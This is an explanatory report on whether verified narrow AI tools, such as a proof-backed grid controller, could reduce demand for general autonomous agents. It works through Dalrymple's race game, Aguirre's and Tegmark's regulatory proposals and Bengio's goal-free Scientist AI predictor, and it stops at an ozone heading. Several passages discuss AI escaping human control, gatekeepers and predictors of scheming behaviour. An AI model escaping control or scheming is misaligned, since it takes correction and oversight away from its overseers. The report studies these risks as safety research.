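# Whether Provably Safe Narrow AI Tools Reduce Demand for General Autonomous Agents

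## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Some AI safety researchers argue that specialised AI tools with mathematically proven safety could weaken demand for general-purpose autonomous AI. For example, an electricity company could buy a controller that only tells power stations and batteries, every few minutes, how much to generate or store so that supply matches demand. The controller would come with a proof that, under stated assumptions about the grid, the frequency of the current stays inside its permitted band. Or the company could tell a general AI agent to "run our energy business". The agent would trade power, negotiate with suppliers, answer customers, rewrite the company's software and do whatever else served the goal, and nobody could list in advance everything it must avoid. The researchers argue that if companies can buy good enough controllers, fewer will want the agent,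 and the developers now competing to build more general and autonomous AI will have less reason to hurry.

One version of the idea comes from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds high-risk research. In *Safeguarded AI*, the founding document of an ARIA programme, Dalrymple (2024) proposed to demonstrate AI with quantitative safety guarantees on problems such as balancing grids, managing supply chains, optimising clinical trials and allocating capacity on mobile networks. Dalrymple wrote that a system's safety does not matter unless the system is "an acceptable substitute for less safe alternatives". The main dispute is whether verified tools are substitutes for general agents in the economic sense.

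### Narrow tools and general agents

A narrow tool is an AI system that is built for one bounded task and acts only within that task. A general agent pursues open-ended goals across many domains with little human direction. These definitions combine autonomy, the degree to which a system acts without human direction, with generality, the range of tasks it can do. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) treats these as two of four dimensions on which AI agents differ, along with efficacy and the complexity of the system's goals. Autonomy and generality can vary separately. A grid controller has a lot of autonomy if nobody approves its individual decisions, but it has almost no generality. A chatbot that can discuss any subject but does nothing until someone types a question is very general but has almost no autonomy.

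*Levels of autonomy* can also mean levels of human involvement. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) grades agents by the role left to the user, which is operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or, at the top level, observer. An observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency stop. The top level includes Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, so a system can have the highest grade of autonomy even if it works only in a very narrow setting.

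In practice, people do conflate the scales of autonomy and generality. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and metrics, includes an autonomy scale that runs from a single automated task, through a range of tasks, to all tasks done without oversight, so a system can move up it by becoming more general. The compendium also notes that another well-known set of autonomy levels correlates with its authors' levels of generality. This matters for the claim because a buyer who only wants unattended automation may end up with a general system if that is how developers sell autonomy.

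In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) adds intelligence as a third property. He describes artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He also explains that narrowness keeps a system's scope and behaviour predictable even when its results are not. A strong chess program, for example, makes moves that no person could predict, but it only plays chess. A fixed scope also makes a proof about a system's behaviour look feasible.

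Aguirre's term "Tool AI" covers both narrow tools and general-purpose systems of roughly human ability, provided that people keep guaranteed control over those systems. An AI research assistant that reads papers in every field and writes code on request could be Tool AI without being a narrow tool. The popularity of such assistants would therefore be weak evidence about whether companies want single-purpose controllers.

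### What a safety proof covers

A verified tool is a narrow tool shipped with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a stated safety requirement, given a stated model of its surroundings. The standard description of the parts comes from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose framework consists of a world model, a specification and a verifier.

The world model is a mathematical description of the environment, including how it responds to what the AI does. For a power grid, it would include the lines and generators, how fast each station can change its output, and how demand can change. A proof needs a world model to cover outcomes in the world, such as no line overheating. Without one, it can only relate the system's inputs to its outputs, for example by showing that the controller never orders a station above its rated power. Where people are involved,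 the model can specify a set of possible behaviours instead of predicting exactly what they will do, and the proof must then hold for every behaviour in the set. A grid model might allow any pattern of demand that stays between two limits and changes no faster than a set rate.

The specification is the precise statement of what the system must do or must never do. For a British grid controller, it might require that the probability of frequency leaving the band from 49.5 to 50.5 hertz over the next hour be at most one in a million. Engineers routinely write such requirements for automated controllers. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that specifications get harder to write as systems work in more general and open-ended settings, and give the example of a chatbot that should never give "harmful" advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who takes it, and people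 disagree about what counts as harm. An instruction like "Run our energy business" is even harder to specify, for the same reasons.

The verifier checks the AI system against the specification within the world model and produces the guarantee. The guarantee can be a formal proof, a bound on the probability of failure, or something weaker, such as an estimate that converges on the right answer as computation increases. A verified tool in the strict sense needs a proof, though the proof may establish a bound on a probability. The proof usually comes with a proof certificate, a record that lets a small trusted program check the proof without repeating the search for it.

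A Lyapunov function, for example, assigns a number to every state of the grid, zero when the grid is in balance and positive otherwise. If the number falls at every step that the world model allows, the grid can never move further from balance by that measure. Finding a suitable function may take a long search, but checking one takes far less work. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's 2026 rewriting of Dalrymple's programme document, relies on this difference: powerful but untrusted AI can do the searching because a simple program checks the result. The same division of labour makes a gatekeeper possible, which is a checking system that lets an AI act only when the action is shown to meet the specification.

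A proof holds only as far as its world model does. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the proof covers n steps. Then the specification holds in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

A grid controller that acts every five minutes takes 288 steps a day and 105,120 a year. If the chance of a modelling error, ε, is one in 100,000 per step, the guaranteed probability of safety is about 99.7% over a day and about 35% over a year. If ε is one in a million, the figure for the year rises to about 90%. These are lower bounds, since a wrong model does not always lead to an accident. Operators can shorten the period the guarantee has to cover by re-verifying the system during operation. They can also compare incoming data with the model and switch to a simpler backup controller when the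 two disagree. The value of ε has to come from knowledge of the grid, because the proof cannot supply it.

A proof also covers only what is in the specification. A controller that provably keeps the frequency steady may still waste fuel. A verified system need not be narrow, either. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives examples that include household robots and a "climate agent" that would design geoengineering schemes, and it aims for methods that eventually work for very capable AI. The claim about demand relies only on the least ambitious part of that programme, where the world models and specifications are easiest to write.

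### Substitutes and complements

Two products are substitutes if improving one or cutting its price reduces demand for the other, as with butter and margarine. They are complements if doing so raises demand for the other, as with printers and ink. Economists measure this relation by dividing the percentage change in sales of one product by the percentage change in the price of the other. A positive result means the products are substitutes, and a negative result means they are complements.

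Suppose that 50 electricity companies pay for general agents, and the price of a verified grid controller falls by 20%. More companies buy the controller. Eight of them drop their general agent, because they used it mostly for grid balancing. Three others buy an agent for the first time, to keep the controller's world model up to date. Sales of agents fall from 50 to 45, a 10% drop, so the measure is −10% ÷ −20% = +0.5 and the products are substitutes. If instead three companies had dropped their agents and eight had bought one for the first time, sales would have risen to 55, the measure would be −0.5, and the same price cut would have helped the sellers of general agents.

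Both flows can occur at once, so the answer depends on their net effect, which is easy to misread from sales figures alone. If agent sales would have risen to 80 without cheap controllers but rose only to 70 with them, the controllers were substitutes even though agent sales went up.

In Dalrymple's design, developers adapt general frontier models to build the world model, search for the proof and train the controller. A customer who buys a verified tool instead of an agent may therefore still be paying indirectly for general AI.

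### Four links and three routes

The claim in its market form is a chain of four links:

1. Developers can build verified tools at a competitive cost, counting the specification, the world model, the proof and their upkeep.
2. Buyers want the tools enough to pay for them.
3. Those buyers then want fewer general agents than they otherwise would.
4. Lower demand for general agents slows the race, meaning the competition among companies or states to build more general and autonomous AI first.

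The effects multiply, so several partial successes can combine into a very small effect. As an invented example, if verified tools are feasible for work that accounts for 30% of spending on general agents, half of the buyers there adopt one, and adopters cut their agent spending by 40%, total spending on agents falls by 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 6%. In a market that doubles every year, that is about one month's growth, and the fourth link, from lower spending to slower development, must still hold.

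Dalrymple set up the ARIA programme to answer three doubts: that nobody can formally specify real-world safety, that provably safe systems would not be economically competitive, and that nobody would use them even if they existed. The programme's goal for applications was to have an organisation run a verified system in production. Achieving that would not show whether the organisation would then buy fewer general agents, or whether any AI developer would slow down as a result.

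That is a smaller gap in Dalrymple's argument than it looks, because tools might help in three ways, and only one of them, replacing agents in the market, depends on all four links.

Verified tools might also give rivals a reason to hold back from unconstrained AI. Companies or states considering this will ask how much they would give up and whether the others would hold back too. The tools could supply some of the lost value while they hold back, and parties who distrust one another can each check a proof certificate for themselves. This is the route Dalrymple himself proposes, and he supports it with a small game-theoretic model. It requires the leading developers, or their governments, to find an agreement worth keeping, but it could work even if no customer prefers a tool to an agent.

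The remaining route is through the law. Aguirre wants governments to cap the computation used for AI and to impose strict liability on developers of systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence, with lighter treatment for more limited systems. Useful tools make such limits easier for voters to accept, because voters give up less if they can have the medicine and the cheap energy anyway. *We don't need AGI for an amazing future*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same point with AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and rates it as more valuable than today's chatbots. This route doesn't depend on customers choosing to avoid general agents, because the law takes the most powerful ones off the market.

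Some critics expect general agents to be more useful than tools, an objection that dates from the debates over "tool AI" in the 2010s. Others doubt that it is practical to build the specifications and world models needed for the problems buyers care about most. Some say that customers do not drive the race to build general AI, and Aguirre partly agrees. He lists military advantage and the pursuit of power among its causes, alongside the money companies hope to make by automating labour. Others worry about spillover, in which work intended for verified tools makes general AI more capable. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple welcomes something close to this, since he wants frontier AI companies to use the programme's open-source proof tools to improve their models' formal reasoning.

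## The case that verified tools make restraint worth choosing

The restraint Dalrymple proposed in his 2024 plan for ARIA is temporary. The few companies and governments able to build the most advanced AI would at first use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees, and would earn money from grid controllers, supply-chain planners and similar systems. Later systems built the same way would help defend society against AI that had escaped human control. Once that defence was good enough, it would be safe to "unleash the full potential of superhuman AI agents".

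Under Dalrymple's plan, the wait would have to last less than 15 years, and the guaranteed systems would have to yield more than 5% of the value that unconstrained AI could produce. He argued that if scientists around the world came to believe such a path existed, cooperation could become a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no player gains by changing course alone.

Dalrymple's argument needs verified tools to earn only 5% of what unconstrained AI would earn. Tools that earned so little would clearly have lost the contest for customers, so he can concede that general agents would be more useful. But his argument depends on changing what the players believe. He estimated that they currently expect the tools to take 30 years of research and capture 3% of the value, and that after a successful programme they would expect 13 years and 6%. He expected the reality to be better than either,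 at ten years and about 17%. A working demonstration, such as one on a power grid, is meant to move opinion towards his estimate.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

People who think nobody can stop the AI race often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma. In the standard example, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, a prosecutor holds two robbery suspects in separate cells. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, they go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, they get token sentences on a lesser charge. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and end up worse off than if both had stayed silent.

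In the AI version of the prisoner's dilemma, racing ahead takes the place of confessing. Two developers might both prefer that neither races, but each gains by racing whatever the other does. Without penalties, a promise to hold back is therefore worth little, because each developer would want to break it even if it were sure the other would keep it.

*The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) discusses a different game, based on a story by Rousseau. Two hunters each choose between chasing a hare and hunting a stag. A hare is worth 3, whatever the other hunter does. A share of the stag is worth 4, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. Each hunter does best by doing what he expects the other to do, so hunting the stag together and chasing hares separately are both equilibria, and the hunters can get stuck chasing hares even though both would be better off with the stag.

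Which outcome the hunters reach depends on how much they trust each other. With these payoffs, a hunter has to be more than 75% sure the other will hunt the stag before joining in is the better bet, since 0.75 × 4 = 3. Skyrms points out that a hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to hunt stag or hare will chase a hare, even though both would prefer the stag. An agreement between stag hunters needs reassurance more than punishment, because neither has any reason to break it while the other keeps it.

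In deadlock, a worse case than the prisoner's dilemma, the players prefer racing together to holding back together, so they have no reason to agree to hold back. In Dalrymple's model, which of these games the players are in depends partly on how much they lose by waiting.

### What the wait costs

Each of the model's two players chooses either safe design, meaning AI with quantitative guarantees, or mainstream development by current methods. Dalrymple scores an accident at 0, no matter who was ahead, and scores winning the race with mainstream AI that works as intended at 1. A player who wins with safe design and has no accident gets a fraction of that 1, which he calls α:

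α = α0(1 − γ^T) + γ^T

Here α0 is the share of unconstrained AI's yearly value that the guaranteed systems earn during the wait, T is the length of the wait in years, and γ is the players' yearly discount factor.

The formula follows from treating the value of AI as a steady income that never ends. A fraction γ^T of that income's present value comes after the wait ends in year T, when a player who chose safe design gets all of the income. The remaining 1 − γ^T comes during the wait, when the player gets only a fraction α0 of the income.

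For the discount rate, Dalrymple used the US federal funds rate at the time, 5.33% a year, to reflect the patience of large investors. That makes γ equal to 1/1.0533, and a pound that arrives in ten years is worth about 59p today. With a wait of ten years and tools that earn 16.9% of unconstrained AI's value,

α = 0.169 × 0.405 + 0.595 ≈ 0.66.

Ten years of restraint therefore gives up about a third of the prize. Most of the remaining 0.66 comes from the years after the wait, and the tools' earnings contribute only about 0.07.

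### The four payoffs

Dalrymple also assumed a 0.6% chance of an accident with safe design and a 50% chance with mainstream development. A player who chooses safe design has a 5% chance of beating one who chooses mainstream development, and players who make the same choice have even odds. The loser gets 10% of the winner's value if the winner's mainstream AI works, and 99% if the winner chose safe design, because Dalrymple expects countries to develop safe systems together and share the benefits.

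If both players choose safe design, each has an expected payoff of 0.994 × 0.995 × 0.663, or about 0.66, where 0.995 is the average of the winner's full share and the loser's 99%. If both choose mainstream development, there is a 50% chance of an accident that leaves them with nothing. Otherwise, each has an even chance of a prize worth 1 or 0.1, so the expected payoff is 0.5 × 0.55, or about 0.28.

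A player who races against a safe rival wins 95% of the time, but half of those wins end in an accident. In the other 5% of cases the safe rival wins and shares the benefits. The total is

0.95 × 0.5 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.994 × 0.99 × 0.663 ≈ 0.51.

The safe player in that contest usually loses, and gets

0.95 × 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.994 × 0.663 ≈ 0.08.

These results match the ones Dalrymple published:

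| Payoff to a player who chooses | Rival chooses safe design | Rival chooses mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| Safe design | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Safe design has a higher payoff than racing against a safe rival (0.66 versus 0.51), but a lower one against a mainstream rival (0.08 versus 0.28). This makes the game a stag hunt, in which both sides do best if both choose restraint.

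### How much the players must trust each other

Dalrymple published these payoffs, along with charts of how the game changes with the length of the wait, the tools' earnings and the accident risk. The thresholds from here on are this report's own calculations from his formulas and inputs.

Suppose a player thinks its rival will choose safe design with probability p. Safe design is the better choice if

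0.656p + 0.080(1 − p) > 0.508p + 0.275(1 − p),

which holds when p is above about 57%. That is less than the 75% that Skyrms's hunters need, but it is still more than a coin toss. Two players who know nothing about each other's intentions would both race.

The 57% also assumes that the players view the situation as favourably as Dalrymple expected it to turn out. He expected opinion after a successful programme to settle at a 13-year wait and 6% of the value, where α is only about 0.54. Cooperation is still an equilibrium there, but against a safe rival, safe design beats racing by only 0.03, and a player would have to be about 87% sure that its rival would also choose safe design. Dalrymple is right that such a shift in opinion would change the game, but it would leave players with very little reason to risk cooperating.

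Rivals may also have unequal chances of winning. If one of them would win a mainstream race 90% of the time, and the other inputs stay the same, the leader needs to be about 72% sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same. The laggard needs to be only about 9% sure, because it expects little from racing. An offer of mutual restraint from the laggard therefore doesn't show that the leader is close to accepting.

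Fear of losing matters less than one might expect. A player who thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as an accident, leaving it with nothing, needs 59% confidence instead of 57%. A player who expects to keep half the winner's value needs only 41%. The loser's share doesn't affect whether mutual restraint is an equilibrium, because a player whose rival has chosen safe design can't lose to mainstream AI.

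### How dangerous they must think racing is

The accident risk of mainstream AI matters much more, and the model sets it at 50%. Dalrymple calls this figure "minimally confident" and bases it on a mathematical argument that even odds are the least committal belief about whether there will be an accident, rather than on evidence. That may be a reasonable place to start, but actual players will act on their own opinions.

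If the players put the risk of an accident below about 34%, racing is the better choice even against a safe rival, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual restraint is worth about 0.66, so racing successfully adds 0.34 and an accident loses 0.66. Because the gain is about half the loss, racing is worthwhile if success is at least about twice as likely as an accident. If the players put the risk above about 93%, safe design is the better choice whatever the rival does.

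Publicly stated estimates don't clearly reach 34%. According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on LessWrong, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have given figures of 10% or more. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that the risk is "not zero". At 10%, a player in Dalrymple's model gets 0.89 by racing against a safe rival and 0.66 by holding back. To close that gap over a ten-year wait, tools alone would have to earn about 78% of what unconstrained AI would earn. If they earned 16.9%, the wait could last only a little over two years.

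Someone can reject the 34% by disputing the scale used to value the outcomes. If an accident means human extinction, it may be far worse than an agreed delay is good. In the essay's model, the threshold is 10% for players who consider disaster nine times as bad as victory is good. Better tools would not settle this dispute, because it is partly about values.

One relaxed player can also spoil an agreement for a worried one. Suppose the worried player puts the accident risk at 50%, the relaxed player puts it at 20%, and each knows the other's view. Against a rival who holds back, the relaxed player gets 0.79 from racing and 0.66 from holding back. Against a rival who races, it gets 0.44 from racing and 0.11 from holding back. The relaxed player will therefore race in either case, and the worried player, knowing this, does best to race too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this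 a "common knowledge" prisoner's dilemma, because only one player needs a dominant reason to defect, as long as the other knows it. Evidence that convinces the relaxed player of the danger could do more for cooperation here than a better grid controller.

Players in a prisoner's dilemma can still reach an agreement, but it needs penalties. If both players put the risk at 10%, a player who cheats while the other stays safe gains 0.23, where winning the race is worth 1. The expected penalty would therefore have to be nearly a quarter of the value of winning, and the other side would have to detect the cheating in time to impose the penalty.

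The 0.6% accident risk for safe design matters much less. With a ten-year wait and earnings of 16.9%, cooperation remains an equilibrium until that risk reaches about 24%. At the less favourable point of 13 years and 6%, the limit is about 7%. Proof may well be the best way to get the risk that low, but the argument would apply equally to any other method that did so as quickly and earned as much.

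### What the tools' earnings add

With Dalrymple's accident risks, cooperation is an equilibrium when α is above about 0.505. Between about 0.28 and 0.505 the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and below 0.28 it is a deadlock. Dalrymple described current opinion as 30 years and 3%, which gives an α of 0.23, so on that view the players would be right not to negotiate.

Discounting alone can lift α above 0.505. If the wait is shorter than about 13 years, more than half of AI's discounted value arrives after it ends, and mutual restraint is an equilibrium even if the tools earn nothing. For longer waits, the tools must earn enough to raise α above the threshold. At Dalrymple's stated limits, a 15-year wait and earnings of 5% of unconstrained AI's value, α is about 0.49, which is just too low. A 15-year wait requires earnings of about 9%. With earnings of 5%, the wait can last only about 14 years,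 roughly one year longer than if the tools earned nothing.

This table gives the share of unconstrained AI's value that tools would have to earn during the wait for cooperation to be an equilibrium:

| Length of wait | Players discount at 5.33% a year | Players discount at 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0% | 0% |
| 10 years | 0% | 20% |
| 15 years | 9% | 35% |
| 20 years | 23% | 42% |
| 30 years | 37% | 48% |

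Impatient players need much more from the tools to make restraint worthwhile. At a discount rate of 10%, the longest wait they would accept without any earnings from the tools falls from 13 years to about seven. The favourable case of ten years and 16.9% becomes a prisoner's dilemma at a rate of about 9.5%, and at 10% its α is 0.49. Such rates are plausible for a company that has to show its investors a return, or for a politician who may be out of office in four years. Using the interest rate on very safe lending probably overstates these players' patience.

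Patience has the opposite effect. Dalrymple also plotted the payoffs at a "distant future" rate of 1% a year, with a ten-year wait and tools earning 16.6%. Under those assumptions, α rises to about 0.92, and the accident risk at which restraint becomes an equilibrium falls from 34% to about 9%. A patient government that agreed with Amodei's lower figure would then be in a stag hunt, but only narrowly. Growth in the value of AI, which the formula leaves out, would also lower the threshold because the years after the wait would count for more.

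Even where cooperation doesn't depend on the tools' earnings, those earnings make it less risky to attempt. With a ten-year wait and no earnings, a player has to be about 70% sure that its rival will cooperate. Earnings of 16.9% lower this to the 57% above. The tools would have to earn about 28% to make safe design the better choice for a player who sees a 50% chance that its rival will cooperate.

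Cutting the wait from ten years to nine also raises α, by as much as increasing the tools' earnings from 16.9% to about 23%. For Dalrymple's purposes, then, a verified system that makes power grids, software or laboratories harder for a rogue AI to attack could be worth more than a profitable one, if it shortens the wait. A pause alone would not have this benefit, because the model assumes that full value arrives after year T, which depends on somebody having made advanced AI safe to use by then.

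Ordinary customers enter the formula only through α0. If an electricity company buys a verified controller, the sale adds slightly to what the strategic players earn while they hold back. The formula doesn't depend on whether the company would have preferred a general agent, because under the agreement nobody sells it an unconstrained one. A sales boom for verified tools would therefore count as evidence for this argument even if sales of general agents were also booming, provided the tools could keep earning without those agents.

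### What the model leaves out

A two-player model leaves out the difficulty of coordinating a larger group. Skyrms cites Hume's example of two neighbours who can easily agree to drain a meadow, where a thousand could not, and notes that laboratory experiments also find cooperation harder in larger groups. Suppose a developer has five rivals, any one of which can ruin the arrangement by racing, and the payoffs are otherwise the same. If the rivals decide independently, the developer needs to be about 89% sure of each one to be 57% sure that all five will hold back.

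The model also leaves out how the players would check on each other, which may be the hardest part in practice. To address some of this, Dalrymple wanted the programme's basic software to be open source and free of patent restrictions, so that countries could use it as a shared platform to verify certificates from one another's AI systems. But a certificate that a particular system obeys an agreed rule cannot show that its owner isn't running another system elsewhere.

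Critics of any such agreement worry about secret development. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that "breakout" would be too easy, because even a few months' lead could be decisive. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, which reprints the passage, replies that players in a stag hunt don't want to break out if they are sure of each other, so the hard part is verification and assurance. Both points can be true, because a stag hunt removes the motive for cheating only among players who already trust one another, and secrecy makes that trust hard to establish.

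Each player in the model chooses once and can't respond to what the other does, but repeating the game can make cooperation easier to sustain. Skyrms takes a prisoner's dilemma in which the payoffs are 4 for cheating a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual cheating and 1 for being cheated, with a 60% chance of another round each time. If both players cooperate until the other cheats and never cooperate again after that, each expects 7.5 in total. Someone who always cheats against this strategy expects 7, so the repeated game is a stag hunt. AI developers that release models every few months can watch each other and respond, which might allow cooperation even among people who think the accident risk is modest. But this only works if there is another round worth playing, and there may not be one after a race that leaves the loser with a tenth of the value.

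In the model, the choice is also all or nothing. Real players could hold back on some systems and race on others, or slow down for six months and see whether anyone follows. These small steps would let them build trust without risking everything on a rival's first move, so the model may be too pessimistic in this respect.

Shorter AI timelines leave less time to build the tools, demonstrate them, change expert opinion and negotiate an agreement before somebody wins the race. The formula for α cannot capture this problem. It counts unconstrained AI as earning its full value from the first day, so bringing that AI closer does not increase the loss from waiting. Dalrymple told ARIA in November 2025 that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he had expected. By May 2026 Ammann, by then the programme's director, considered a timely international consensus less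 likely than it had seemed in 2024, and had turned the programme towards making society more resilient.

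## The case that useful tools make limits on general agents affordable

Dalrymple's plan depends on developers or governments choosing restraint because it is in their interest. Aguirre and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, would rely on the law. Governments would forbid or delay general agents, and tools would only have to be good enough for voters and ministers to accept the economic cost. Suppose general agents would add £100 billion a year to a country's economy, and tools alone would add £70 billion. With the tools, a ban on agents would cost £30 billion a year instead of £100 billion.

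### Aguirre's gates

Aguirre calls his proposed limits "gates" and would close them to systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, he sorts other systems by how many of these properties they have. He sees systems with one of them as the least problematic, such as a bot that bids in auctions, which is autonomous but neither general nor very capable, or AlphaGo, which is very capable but only plays Go. Systems with two of the properties are more useful and riskier, and he would allow them with much closer management. One example is an "oracle" that can answer hard questions in any field but does nothing with the answers.

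Aguirre thinks people would lose "surprisingly little" this way. They have barely begun to use the AI that already exists, and some of the most capable systems, such as those for recognising images or making scientific predictions, are fairly narrow. Medicine already has biologists and chemists who could use better tools. He admits that cures would take longer to arrive and calls this "a real cost". He answers that a society can wait and still build AGI later, once someone knows how to do it safely, but may not get a second chance if it rushes. This is a good reason for young and patient people to wait, but a weaker one for people who are already ill.

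Aguirre proposes computation caps, enforced partly through security features built into chips, and strict liability. These would also change what companies want to buy and sell. Under strict liability, developers pay for harm even if they were not careless, but makers of more limited and controllable systems could qualify for safe harbours that protect them from it. An energy company might then find a grid controller much cheaper to insure than an agent, even if the agent does more.

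In this plan, verified tools can supply some of the benefits people give up by limiting general agents, and proof can also help enforce the limits. Aguirre wants any autonomous system to come with a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe that number. He hopes developers will eventually prove properties such as "a person can always shut this down", but says such proofs are feasible today only for short programs and simple properties. He wants the US government to fund this work, along with secure chips and rewriting existing software to be verifiably secure, as an "Apollo project" instead of a race to AGI.

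### Tegmark's national standards

*The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024) defines tool AI as AI "that we can control and that helps us accomplish specific goals". Under this definition, being sold for one job isn't enough to make a product a tool. Tegmark wants each country to set safety standards for AI, as it does for drugs and aircraft. Developers couldn't sell AGI until they could give a quantitative guarantee of its safety. For comparison, he cites limits of 0.0001% per hour on jet engine failures and 0.0001% per year on reactor meltdowns. He would also restrict the development of potentially uncontrollable AGI, as governments do with research that could start a pandemic.

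Tegmark expects the United States and China each to restrict its own companies out of self-interest, without waiting for a treaty, since an AGI that nobody controls would be a disaster for the country that built it too. The two could then align their standards and press other countries to follow. This assumes that restraint is the better choice whatever a rival does. In Dalrymple's model, that is true only if the players put the chance of an accident above about 93%. Tegmark may well put it that high, since he thinks it highly unlikely that anyone will learn to control AGI in time at the present pace. For a government that put it at 50%, the better choice would still depend on what its rival was doing.

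Tegmark says that waiting "another couple of decades" for beneficial AGI would be worthwhile, because for now AGI would add little to what tools can deliver. In Dalrymple's model, a wait that long makes sense only if the tools earn at least 23% of what unconstrained AI would. Tegmark's plan therefore depends more on tools being valuable than Dalrymple's shorter wait does.

Tegmark has kept to this position. Nextgov's *'Team Human' vs. AI* (2024) quotes him calling AGI "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable" at a conference in Lisbon. According to the Greek news site Newsbomb, he told the Italian newspaper Corriere della Sera that the heads of the AI companies know the dangers but don't trust one another, so the rest of the world has to help them stop. More recently he debated the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who is far less worried about AI taking over. According to Etzioni (2026),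 in *Etzioni on AI*, both men distrust companies to regulate themselves and would limit an AI system's access to what its task requires. Such a rule would make even a general model behave more like a narrow tool, because a model that can reach only the grid's controls can't rewrite the company's software.

Politicians have started to propose laws of this kind, but for superintelligence rather than general agents. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, describes a bill that the MP Alex Sobel introduced in Britain in September 2026 to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI powerful enough to outcompete humanity. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced similar legislation. Miotti's organisation, ControlAI, has circulated a draft that would let other AI development continue. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter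 than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want AI companies to agree on limits to how intelligent their systems become, with safeguards before each increase. Limits on intelligence alone would still let buyers choose any general agent below the limit, so narrow tools would have to compete with those agents.

### A predictor with no goals

Scientist AI is a detailed design for the kind of passive oracle Aguirre describes. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, leads work on it at the research organisation LawZero. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes its central part, a model that estimates how likely any statement is to be true. The model could predict what a scheming person would do without scheming itself, much as a detective can predict a burglar's next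 move.

The first step is to label the training data. If a web page claims that a drug cures migraine, the system records that the page made the claim and treats the drug's effectiveness as a separate unknown. The predictor then has to model why people write what they write, which should make it less likely to copy their goals. The system can record measurements and proven theorems as facts.

Training then rewards the predictor only for explaining this fixed dataset. Developers are not allowed to select a version because its answers had good effects after release or even pleased users. This rules out the usual kind of reinforcement learning, where a system tries actions and is rewarded for their results. Bengio and colleagues think such rewards are one way AI systems acquire goals nobody specified.

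Finally, ordinary software around the predictor decides what to do with its answers. Before releasing one, it asks the predictor for the probability of a specified harm if the answer goes out, p₁, and if it does not, p₀. It withholds the answer if the increase in log-odds,

ln[p₁/(1 − p₁)] − ln[p₀/(1 − p₀)],

reaches a set threshold. An answer that doubles the risk from one in a million to two in a million scores about 0.69. One that raises it from 10% to 11% scores only about 0.11, although it adds far more risk in absolute terms, so the operator has to choose the threshold with the background risk in mind. Many acceptable answers can also add up to a dangerous total, and Bengio and colleagues set a separate limit for that.

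Their main safety result concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor by accident:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

They group possible predictors by how well they fit the training data. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training starts, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million. They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor that checks a mental health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 conversation turns for each of 100 users. If each error had a 1% chance and all were independent, the probability of making all 10,000 errors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

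Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the errors might not be independent, and a single blind spot could cause thousands of them at once. They also say that nobody can compute C or R directly in practice. Tests could show that a claimed value of R is too low, but tests alone could not show that it is right. The predictor therefore has a reasoned argument for its safety, which is much weaker than a verified tool's machine-checkable proof.

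### Whether the predictor would be outcompeted

Bengio and colleagues take up the objection that competitive AI has to run experiments, ask questions and adapt as it goes, so a system without goals would lose to one with goals. They answer that the whole system can do these things even if the predictor doesn't pursue goals. People, or software they can read and audit, would decide which database to search or which experiment to run, consulting the predictor at each step. The predictor could learn from past records what a search is likely to find. Any learned component that picks searches would have to aim at better predictions, with no reward for effects on the world.

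This answers the objection that a predictor can't be part of an active system. It doesn't show that such a system would do as well as an agent trained directly on results, and the paper reports no experiment comparing them. An agent trained by trial and error on thousands of negotiations may learn tactics that no programmer would think to write into the surrounding software. Bengio and colleagues leave the design of full agents for later work, and they note that their safety argument would no longer cover the predictor if it were trained on feedback from its own actions. If that kind of training makes products much better, the predictor-based design will need legal support to survive in the market.

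The predictor is also extremely general, since it is meant to assess any statement that has a truth value. If it succeeded, it would show that buyers can do without agency in the model itself, which helps Aguirre's case, but it would be little evidence that they can do without generality. Viet Nam News's *AI tools can bring benefits, but superintelligence poses different risks* (2026) reports a different argument from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who wants tools to be narrow because a narrow system's failures are usually confined to its own task. Bengio and colleagues accept that their guarantees don't prevent someone from building the predictor into an agent. Someone who obtained the predictor and removed the auditing software would have most of what a powerful agent needs, which isn't true of someone who stole a narrow tool such as a grid controller.

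### What happened with ozone

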